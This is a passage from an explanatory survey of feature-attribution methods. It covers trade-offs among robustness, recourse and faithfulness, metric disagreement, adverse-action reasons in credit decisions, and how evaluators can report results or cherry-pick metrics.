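- **The metric.** Suppose a little noise changes a classifier's answer from "beagle" to "foxhound". A faithful explanation should change too, but many robustness scores penalise any change. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, object that such scores confuse a fragile explanation with a sensitive model. Comparing explanations only where the prediction stays the same removes this conflict, and Bhatt and colleagues' definition of sensitivity already did so.

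Only a proof rules out better methods, and only where its assumptions hold.

### Helpful advice has to jump

Fokkema and colleagues consider a person who wants a different output and can change their features only so far. An attribution provides recourse if it points towards a good enough result within reach:

$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x), \qquad \alpha > 0,\quad \lVert y - x\rVert \le \delta,\quad u(x, y) \ge \tau$$

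Here $y$ is the changed input, $\delta$ is the furthest the person can move, $u$ is what the change is worth to them, and $\tau$ is the least they would accept. This definition is lenient because the attribution can point in any direction that works, its length doesn't matter, and it can be anything if no change within reach works. "Robust" here means continuous, so the attribution can't jump as the input changes gradually.

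Even a model with one feature, $f(x) = x^2$, can produce the conflict. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move up to 2 units either way. Moving left works for anyone at 0.75 or below, and moving right works for anyone at −0.75 or above. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, so a continuous attribution must be zero somewhere in between. A zero attribution gives no direction, even though anyone in that interval could succeed by moving either way.

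The theorem extends this argument to any number of features. It assumes that the value of a change depends only on the model's outputs before and after, that some improvement in the output would satisfy the person but an unchanged output would not, and that the input can move more than $\delta$ along a straight line. Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both robust and able to provide recourse.

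Some models avoid this trade-off. If the accepted inputs form a convex region (one without dents or holes), as they do in linear lending models, every rejected person has a single nearest accepted point, and the direction to it changes smoothly as the person's inputs change. Fokkema and colleagues still expect the trade-off in most models used in practice, because adding one squared term to a linear model can create it.

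The example comes from one author's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch rail card. An imaginary checker accepts a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients assigned zero to every pixel, while SHAP assigned every pixel the same tiny negative value. Following any of these attributions would have left the contrast unchanged, although darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

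Counterfactuals fail in the opposite way, because they always provide recourse but their advice can change abruptly between nearly identical people. If a model accepts everyone outside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the nearest way out is to the right for a person at (0.01, 0) and to the left for a person at (−0.01, 0).

This may barely change a robustness score averaged over many inputs, because it affects only inputs near the centre. Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing such points as rare, since everyone close to one has a neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases everyone could be close to one.

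### What a correct total can hide

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attributions that are "complete" and "linear". Attributions are complete if they sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. They are linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Sarpong and Commey list both properties as unconditional for exact Shapley values, and integrated gradients has them too.

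The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution and must choose between two claims about the model near the input, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. For any way of reading the attribution:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the chance of choosing correctly for the least favourable model that fits the first claim, and sensitivity is the same for the second. This "sensitivity" is unrelated to robustness. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, and always answering "rises" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so the sum is 1 in both cases. No reading of the attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

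For example, two models with one feature can both output 5 at the baseline of 0 and 10 at the real input of 10, even though near 10 the first model's output rises by 1 per unit and the second's falls by 1 per unit. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output, 10 − 5 = 5, for both, so it can't be used to tell the models apart. The proof constructs such pairs for any two local behaviours by changing the model away from the input until the attributions match. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

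The problem therefore arises only when the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question and the class of models is flexible enough to vary in this way, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of linear models. Plain gradients avoid the problem for small enough changes because they don't depend on a distant baseline.

The guarantee covers the least favourable models, so attributions could still work well on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checking whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

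One of these tests can fail a correct attribution, even for a linear model, because it treats a positive attribution as a prediction that increasing the feature will raise the output. Suppose a score rises by 1 for every thousand of income, and the average income is 50 thousand. An applicant on 40 thousand gets an attribution of −10 for income, although earning more would raise the score. The attribution is correctly negative because this income is below average. Dividing it by the income's difference from the average, −10 / −10 = 1, gives the right direction.

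So the experiment is good evidence against reading SHAP values as advice, which Bilodeau and colleagues show people do, but weaker evidence that the values contain no useful information. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, because the theorem covers every way of reading the attribution.

### Two features that do the same job

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a result about rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. They use these terms:

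- **Faithful:** if the model's attribution for one feature is higher than for another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every retrained copy of the model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair ahead of the other, with no ties.

"Complete" therefore doesn't refer to attributions adding up. The earlier theorem is about the consequences of combining completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe it as a proof that the two can't coexist.

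Suppose a lender records both monthly and annual income, which carry nearly the same information. Training picks one of them more or less at random and mostly ignores the other:

| | Monthly income | Annual income |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution in copy 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attribution in copy 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Suppose one copy of a model relies more on monthly income and another relies more on annual income. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both copies. Whichever feature comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to one copy. Giving each copy its own ranking is faithful but unstable, and declaring a tie is incomplete.

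Caraker and colleagues have checked this proof with the proof assistant Lean. It assumes only that for each pair of correlated features, at least one copy ranks the first feature higher and at least one ranks the second higher. This is sure to happen if the two features are interchangeable in the data and a partly random training procedure treats them alike. Two copies then disagree about the pair half the time.

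Correlation between features doesn't by itself force a trade-off, although the paper's subtitle suggests it does. If monthly income came from payslips and annual income was the applicant's rough guess, every copy of the model might rely more on monthly income, and one ranking could satisfy all three requirements.

The problem seems to be common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. However, their formula for its severity overestimated the effect in their experiments with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts that the favoured feature will get 5.3 times as many splits as its twin, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The impossibility proof doesn't use this formula.

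The theorem is also compatible with high stability scores, because it requires identical rankings, while scorecards usually report average agreement. If two copies rank ten features identically except for swapping the top two, their rank correlation is still 0.988. Even with a score that high, the main reason given in a refusal letter could depend on the random seed.

### The price of averaging

When attributions disagree, an obvious response is to average them. Bhatt and colleagues show what this does to sensitivity, which they define as how much an explanation changes between an input and its neighbours with the same output:

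$$\mu_A\big(w g_1 + (1-w) g_2\big) \le w\,\mu_A(g_1) + (1-w)\,\mu_A(g_2)$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are two explanation methods, $w$ is the weight on the first, and $\mu_A$ is average sensitivity. They take this to mean that a mixture is no more sensitive than either method alone, but the inequality only limits the mixture's sensitivity to the weighted average of the two. With sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.5 and equal weights, the mixture could have a sensitivity of 0.3, three times that of the better method. The mixture is guaranteed to be no more sensitive than the better method only if the weights are chosen carefully, since all the weight can go to that method.

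Averaging can also make attributions less concentrated. The attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each place all their weight on one feature, so their entropy is 0, the best possible. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features.

Bhatt and colleagues tested a related idea called AVA, which replaces an input's Shapley values with a weighted average of those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. Closer neighbours count for more. Lower is better for both measures here:

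| Dataset | Sensitivity, SHAP | Sensitivity, AVA | Entropy, SHAP | Entropy, AVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.16 | 0.07 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| Iris (flowers) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| MIMIC (hospital records) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 2.33 | 2.61 |

The hospital model predicts sepsis from 17 features, so the entropy can't exceed ln 17 ≈ 2.83, its value when every feature gets equal credit. AVA's explanations come fairly close to that. One likely reason is that neighbouring patients' explanations emphasise different features, and the average keeps a little of each. On the other datasets, sensitivity fell without entropy rising.

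Bhatt and colleagues measured faithfulness for the standard methods but not for AVA. This gap matters because an explanation built from other patients could overlook what is unusual about the patient in question. In the extreme case, a method that gave every patient the same attribution would be perfectly robust but would not explain any patient's prediction.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights separately for each image. Their method works for any metric that has this form:

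$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \gamma_1 \phi - \gamma_2 \rVert^2\right]$$

The term $\gamma_1$ extracts a quantity from the attribution $\phi$, and $\gamma_2$ is the value that quantity should have. For infidelity, $\gamma_1\phi$ is the output change that the attribution predicts and $\gamma_2$ is the change that occurs. For sensitivity, $\gamma_1$ leaves the attribution unchanged and $\gamma_2$ is the attribution of a slightly altered image. Both metrics are quadratic in the weights, so a standard solver can find the best mixture for either metric or for any weighted sum of the two.

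Mixing attributions helps because their errors can cancel. If one attribution overestimates an output change by 0.2 and another underestimates it by 0.2, each has a squared error of 0.04, but their average has no error. Decker and colleagues prove that a mixture scores at least as well as the weighted average of the scores of the attributions in it, and that the gain is larger when those attributions disagree more.

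They combined seven methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-18 classifier:

| Explanation | Relative input stability (lower is better) | Infidelity, zeros (lower is better) | ROAD, 10% removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture optimised for infidelity | 5.73 | 2.82 | −2.66 |
| Mixture optimised for both | 3.62 | 2.83 | −3.30 |
| Mixture optimised for robustness | 3.27 | 2.97 | −3.36 |
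| Plain average of the seven | 5.33 | 3.16 | −2.21 |
| Best single method | 3.61 | 3.14 | −3.09 |

Robustness and faithfulness trade off slightly when infidelity is the measure of faithfulness. The mixture optimised for robustness has about 5% worse infidelity than the mixture optimised for infidelity. Optimising for both keeps almost all of this faithfulness and gains most of the robustness. The trade-off disappears when ROAD is the measure, and the mixture optimised for robustness does best. An evaluator could therefore report that robustness reduces faithfulness or improves it, depending on the metric.

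The solver computed infidelity using blur, while the table uses zeros. None of the three columns is exactly what the solver optimised, so the gains don't come only from fitting one score.

However, the robust mixture's heatmaps may depend too little on the model's weights. Guided Backpropagation was by far the most robust of the seven methods, so the solver probably gave it a large share of the mixture, and its heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's weights. Running the same randomisation test on the mixture would show whether it has this problem too.

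The mixtures show only the best that these seven methods can achieve in combination. An eighth method might improve both scores at once, so the mixtures also can't establish that a trade-off is unavoidable.

### Locating a conflict within one explanation

An average over 500 photographs can also hide where a conflict arises. Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, propose two tools for finding it and test them on image classifiers. The first, an incompatibility index, measures how systematically two criteria conflict for a single input. The second, a generalised eigen-analysis, shows where in the attribution the trade-offs are concentrated.

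This kind of eigen-analysis compares two quadratic penalties by finding the patterns of change on which they differ most. Suppose that changing two attributions by $a$ and $b$ incurs a penalty of $4a^2 + b^2$ on one metric and $a^2 + 4b^2$ on the other. The ratio of the first penalty to the second is 4 for a change to the first attribution alone, ¼ for a change to the second alone, and somewhere in between for any other change. With thousands of pixels, the extreme patterns might be the edges of an object or a patch of background.

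That is more useful to a developer than a rank correlation between metrics because it identifies the part of the heatmap to investigate. But high incompatibility alone doesn't show whether the criteria truly conflict or one of the metrics is badly designed.

### Ways around the theorems

Each theorem rules out a particular combination of demands, so relaxing or replacing one of them can be enough.

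Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with the question someone needs answered and running the model to answer it. An auditor can find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark by altering the watermark and checking whether the output changes. The researchers calculate that for a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect an output change of more than 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Cheon and colleagues' responsiveness score applies the same principle to loan applicants.

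For recourse, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of options. With $f(x) = x^2$, everyone between −0.75 and 0.75 would learn that both directions work. A person who moves from −0.8 to −0.7 then gains an option and keeps the old one, so the advice never reverses. But the explanation is longer and therefore less concentrated. They also suggest explaining with more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected photograph, but the person still has to work out how.

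Caraker and colleagues give up on ranking every pair of features. They typically train 25 copies of the model, average the SHAP values, and treat two features as unresolved if the average difference between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. They need this threshold because averages over a finite number of copies almost never tie exactly. The result describes what this kind of model tends to learn from the data, which is useful to a scientist studying the data but a poor basis for a refusal letter. If the lender used copy 1, the applicant's result depended on monthly income, and the tied averages of 0.45 and 0.45 don't show that.

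Grouping features can make faithfulness metrics agree. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that explanation methods and faithfulness metrics disagree because of interactions between groups of features. If the features are grouped so that no interactions between groups remain, one explanation is best on all the faithfulness metrics. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are grouped in the earlier model $0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$, the group contributes 0.6 and $x_3$ contributes 0.3, whether the evaluator removes each part or keeps only that part. However, a single score for the group hides the redundancy inside it.

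## How should an evaluator choose when metrics conflict?

Grouping features can make some faithfulness metrics agree, but two credible metrics will often still rank the same explanations in opposite orders. How an evaluator should respond depends on why the metrics disagree. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons, and argue that metrics mostly disagree because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement that each metric completes differently.

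### Three readings of a disagreement

A faithful explanation describes the model accurately, but a list of features isn't yet a claim that can be accurate or inaccurate. "Income and debt" could mean that the output depends on income and debt, or that those two features are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues write every metric in one form:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

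Here $e$ is the explanation and $s$ is the model's score. The evaluator draws comparisons $\omega$ from a distribution $\nu$, uses the rule $\ell$ to judge how well the model's response fits the explanation's claim, and combines the judgements with $\mathcal{A}$, usually a mean. A choice of $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$ is a "faithfulness specification". The eight faithfulness metrics described earlier can be rewritten this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. For example, comprehensiveness and AOPC share the rule that the score should fall and differ only in their comparisons, with comprehensiveness using a single deletion and AOPC a series of growing deletions.

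One approach is to choose the metric that tests the claim people will use the explanation to make. A developer who plans to remove a data source needs comprehensiveness, which tests whether the output depends on that source. A loan officer who will read only the highlighted fields needs sufficiency, which tests whether those fields alone are enough to produce the output.

Another reading is that the metrics are noisy measures of the same quantity, in which case an evaluator would look for the most reliable one or average several. The reliability tests of Tomsett and colleagues fit this reading, and include a check of whether different metrics give the same method similar scores. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes "diagnosticity", the probability that a metric rates the more faithful of two explanations as better.

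Diagnosticity helps eliminate metrics that can't distinguish a good explanation from a random one, but it can't determine whether to use comprehensiveness or sufficiency when they conflict. In the earlier model $0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$, the two metrics rank $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ in opposite orders even though neither has any sampling error, so more data wouldn't make them agree.

Metrics may also conflict because people mean different things by faithfulness, as they do by fairness. One person might require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, while another might only require that removing the highlighted features lowers the model's output. They need to agree on which requirement matters before they compute any metrics.

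Shanklin and colleagues reject this reading for the metrics they study, because all eight test a claim against the model's outputs. This is partly because their framework admits only metrics that use the model through its outputs. It excludes retraining tests such as ROAR and tests that replace a model's internal activations. Their argument is therefore convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it doesn't settle a dispute between someone who studies outputs and someone who studies circuits. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, and accept that more than one reading can apply at once.

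An evaluator can check for noise by rerunning each metric with new random samples and new inputs. If a metric's ranking changes between runs, noise is a likely cause of the disagreement. If the rankings stay the same and the metrics still disagree, they are probably measuring different things.

### Which reasons belong in a refusal letter?

Shanklin and colleagues try out their approach on US credit denials, where a lender must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored and must include every principal one. The lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

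The CFPB does not require lenders to use any single method of choosing the reasons. A lender can, for example, pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

This is simple subtraction when a scorecard adds up points for each factor. It is harder when factors interact, because they then have no separate scores to compare. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a solution at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it:

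1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group closely related features into factors, such as several measures of late payment.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the applicant's log-odds of default, with the reference as the baseline.
4. Give the factors with the largest values as the reasons.

If the model has no interactions and the lender averages over references who only just passed, this gives exactly the CFPB's first method.

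Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure also amounts to a faithfulness metric. The metric replaces the applicant's values with the reference's for random groups of factors, then correlates the fall in log-odds with the share of the letter's reasons in each group. With the right weights on the groups, the bank's procedure always produces the highest-scoring letter, so a high score is not evidence for the procedure. Writing out the metric does expose choices that someone has to justify, and they examine two of them.

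#### The reference applicant

A reference close to the approval cutoff has good support. The letter explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the CFPB's first example uses applicants who only just passed. The letter is also meant to educate applicants, who need to know where they fell short of qualifying.

The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues' illustration uses a much safer one. In their simulated credit-card data, the model refuses anyone with a default probability above 25%. The reference, set at the 75th percentile of each feature, has a default probability of 1.6%. For one refused applicant with a probability of 29.4%, the procedure attributes 59% of the difference in log-odds from the reference to credit age and 36% to recent credit inquiries.

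That applicant's log-odds are 3.24 above the reference's but only 0.22 above the cutoff, so about 93% of the difference that the letter explains is the gap between a barely acceptable applicant and a very safe one. However, the law supports a nearby reference less strongly than the letter's purpose does, because the CFPB's second example uses the average of all applicants.

Even when the reference is near the cutoff, the main reason can depend on which people are in the comparison group. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who only just passed, the applicant's main problem was the delinquency. With the same model, but compared with people who only just passed and had more similar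 delinquency histories, the same applicant's main problem was revolving credit use, because that group used only 27% on average. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the Shapley rule doesn't determine which comparison group to use. Sudjianto also worked on the bank's proposal.

#### Factors that matter together

Shanklin and colleagues reach no conclusion about joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4 only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features.

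| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file were wrong, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it.

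Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution either. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting either one alone leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives neither factor any credit for it. Shapley values split the effect between the factors, which avoids counting it twice, while the effects of single corrections point applicants to errors and useful changes. The law doesn't specify which matters more, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking still has to defend it. They leave how to judge each comparison and how to combine the results for future work.

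In this example, a letter that named all four factors would avoid the conflict. The conflict returns when an applicant has too many plausible reasons to fit in the letter.

### Four rules applied to four methods

An explanation's purpose can narrow the choice of faithfulness metric, but most evaluators care about other criteria too and need a rule for combining them. These scores for four invented methods run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

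| Method | Change when weights are random (sanity check) | Score lost without the highlighted features | Score kept with only the highlighted features | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

**Applying minimum thresholds and then ranking selects B.** Suppose the evaluator rejects any method that scores below 0.5 on the sanity check or on robustness, then ranks the rest by the score lost. D fails the sanity check, A fails on robustness, and B beats C by 0.70 to 0.60. A threshold makes sense where failure undermines every other score. The sanity check is a good candidate because an explanation that hardly depends on the model is poor evidence about it. The legal requirement to give the actual reasons can also be treated as a threshold, since a lender can't make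 up for a false reason by keeping the letter short. The robustness threshold is harder to defend, and lowering it to 0.3 would readmit A, which would then rank first.

A Pareto front keeps A, B and D and removes C, because B is better than C in every column. It doesn't choose among the remaining three, but it needs no weights or common scale, so it is a good way to discard inferior options before making that harder choice. However, B leads C by only 0.05 in two columns. If the scores vary by that much between runs, C may belong on the front too.

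*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a Pareto front to compare explanation quality with running time. Its Sampling Owen method was on the front for four of six dataset-model combinations, and for one of them it nearly matched the best method's quality while running about 15 times faster. To keep the charts readable, the analysis leaves out a method that took over three hours on one dataset. A slow method still belongs on the front if it has the best quality, so readers can't confirm those fronts from the charts.

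**Equal weights select D.** The averages are 0.64, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.69. D wins because its high scores in two columns make up for explanations that barely change when the model's weights are randomized. Fixing the metric weights in advance stops the evaluator from adjusting them to get a particular winner, but it doesn't make them right. If the other columns share the remaining weight equally, a weight of 0.3 on the sanity check would select B and 0.4 would select A. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) uses a weighted rule for a slightly different purpose, combining explanations from several methods into one while balancing faithfulness, complexity and stability by rank.

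**Choosing a single metric by how the explanation will be used leads to A or D.** The developer who wants to remove a data source would use the score lost and choose A. The loan officer who reads only the highlighted fields would use the score kept and choose D, despite its poor sanity check. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) objects to relying on such proxies at all, because they don't measure how an explanation affects real decisions. If the loan officer's accuracy matters most, the best single metric is probably that accuracy, measured with and without the explanation.

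The most defensible approach here is to reject methods that fail the sanity check, then rank the rest by the metric that fits the use. The developer still gets A, but the loan officer now gets B. Weights are better kept for cases where someone can say how much of one quality they would give up for another. The report should still include the remaining columns, since the developer should know that A's explanations are fragile. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise recommend using several complementary metrics with different but reasonable settings.

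### What a reader needs to re-rank the methods

Someone with a different purpose may want to apply another rule to the same results. That is possible only if the evaluator discloses more than the winner:

| Disclose | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Raw scores for every method, and whether high or low is better | Apply other weights, thresholds or normalisation |
| Metric settings, such as the software version, the number of features removed and the size of the noise | Repeat the calculation, or spot two metrics that share a name |
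| Baseline values used by each method and each metric | See whether a match between them favoured one method |
| Spread across inputs, random samples and retrained models | Judge whether a lead could be chance |
| Criteria and methods left out, with the reasons | Check whether leaving them out changed the winner |

The last row would have helped readers of Afifi's heatmap, which omitted two columns where the model with the most wins came last. A useful way to report spread is the one in *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026), which repeats its selection on random resamples of the results and reports how often each selected option stays in the top two ranks. "First in 60% of resamples" is more informative than "first", although resampling can't show how a different baseline would have changed the results.

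Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item reporting checklist in July 2026, which they describe as a proposal and not an agreed standard. It covers three areas:

- **The question:** the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the display transforms the attributions, and the baseline.
- **The method:** what stands in for an absent feature, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical rules the method satisfies, and the approximations and random seeds.
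- **The evidence:** a sanity check, at least one faithfulness metric and one robustness metric, and the known failure modes that apply.

Their sample report on a credit model fits in a paragraph, so the checklist isn't much of a burden. It says that SHAP compared each applicant with 1,000 records from the training data, so the attributions explain how an applicant differs from typical people in the data, not from those who only just passed. It also warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. But it omits the robustness score, which is on the checklist, and its infidelity of 0.012 is hard to interpret without another method's score on the same model.

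The checklist is designed for reporting an attribution, so a scorecard that compares several methods also needs the raw scores of the methods that did worse and a list of what the evaluator left out. Because the checklist asks for "at least one" metric of each kind, an evaluator can compute ten and report only the one with the best result.

### Picking the flattering metric

If the right metric depends on the purpose, an evaluator can look at all the results and then find a purpose that suits the preferred winner. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show how easily this could happen. A lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the changes that would have got her approved are:

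- being a man and earning €28,000, which changes two features
- having a permanent job, earning €26,000 and being 31, which changes three

Counting the features changed favors the explanation that reveals the model's use of gender. A lender who wants to hide this can rescale the features and score by distance instead. The revealing explanation then has a distance of 1.044 and the harmless one 1.025, so the harmless one scores better. Both metrics are standard, and the lender could plausibly justify either.

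Even if the lender named the metric in advance, it could still change which explanation scores best by choosing how to scale the features. Hinns and colleagues rescale each numeric feature by its range among the applicant and the five candidate explanations. If the lender divided income by €200,000 and age by 60 years instead, the explanation that mentions gender would again score best.

Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picked explanations can be hard to identify, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure, because cherry-picking often changes the usual metrics less than ordinary variation among valid counterfactuals does. They recommend constraining the procedure in advance instead of relying on detection. Elangovan and Ting warn of the same kind of selective reporting with stability scores.

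The usual reply is that evaluators can register their choice before they see the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI evaluations, covers whether evaluators published a timestamped plan stating what they will measure, what claim it should support and how they will select or exclude tasks. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of how language models learn and lose rules during training, gives an example. The researchers recorded every metric, threshold and prediction used to test their claims before the relevant data existed or anyone had read it, and added later changes as dated amendments. They also reported the failures, including two of the seven outcomes they had said in advance would count as refutations.

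*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that registration only works if researchers report every planned analysis and every deviation from the plan, and that the people who most need the discipline may be the least likely to adopt it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that language-processing experiments are easier to run than clinical trials, where registration is common. An evaluator could therefore compute every metric privately, register the flattering one and compute it again. Testing on new inputs wouldn't help much, because a method that did well on a metric the first time would probably do well again.

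A registered plan should therefore give the reasons for choosing the metric as well as its name and settings, so that others can judge whether it fits the use. It is safer still to have an auditor with no stake in the result choose the metric. For refusal letters, a lender could register which comparison group it will use, how it will group features, how many reasons it will give and how it will treat joint effects before scoring any applicants. If another comparison group would change an applicant's main reason for refusal from delinquency to revolving credit, the applicant would at least know that the lender hadn't chosen the group to suit the case.
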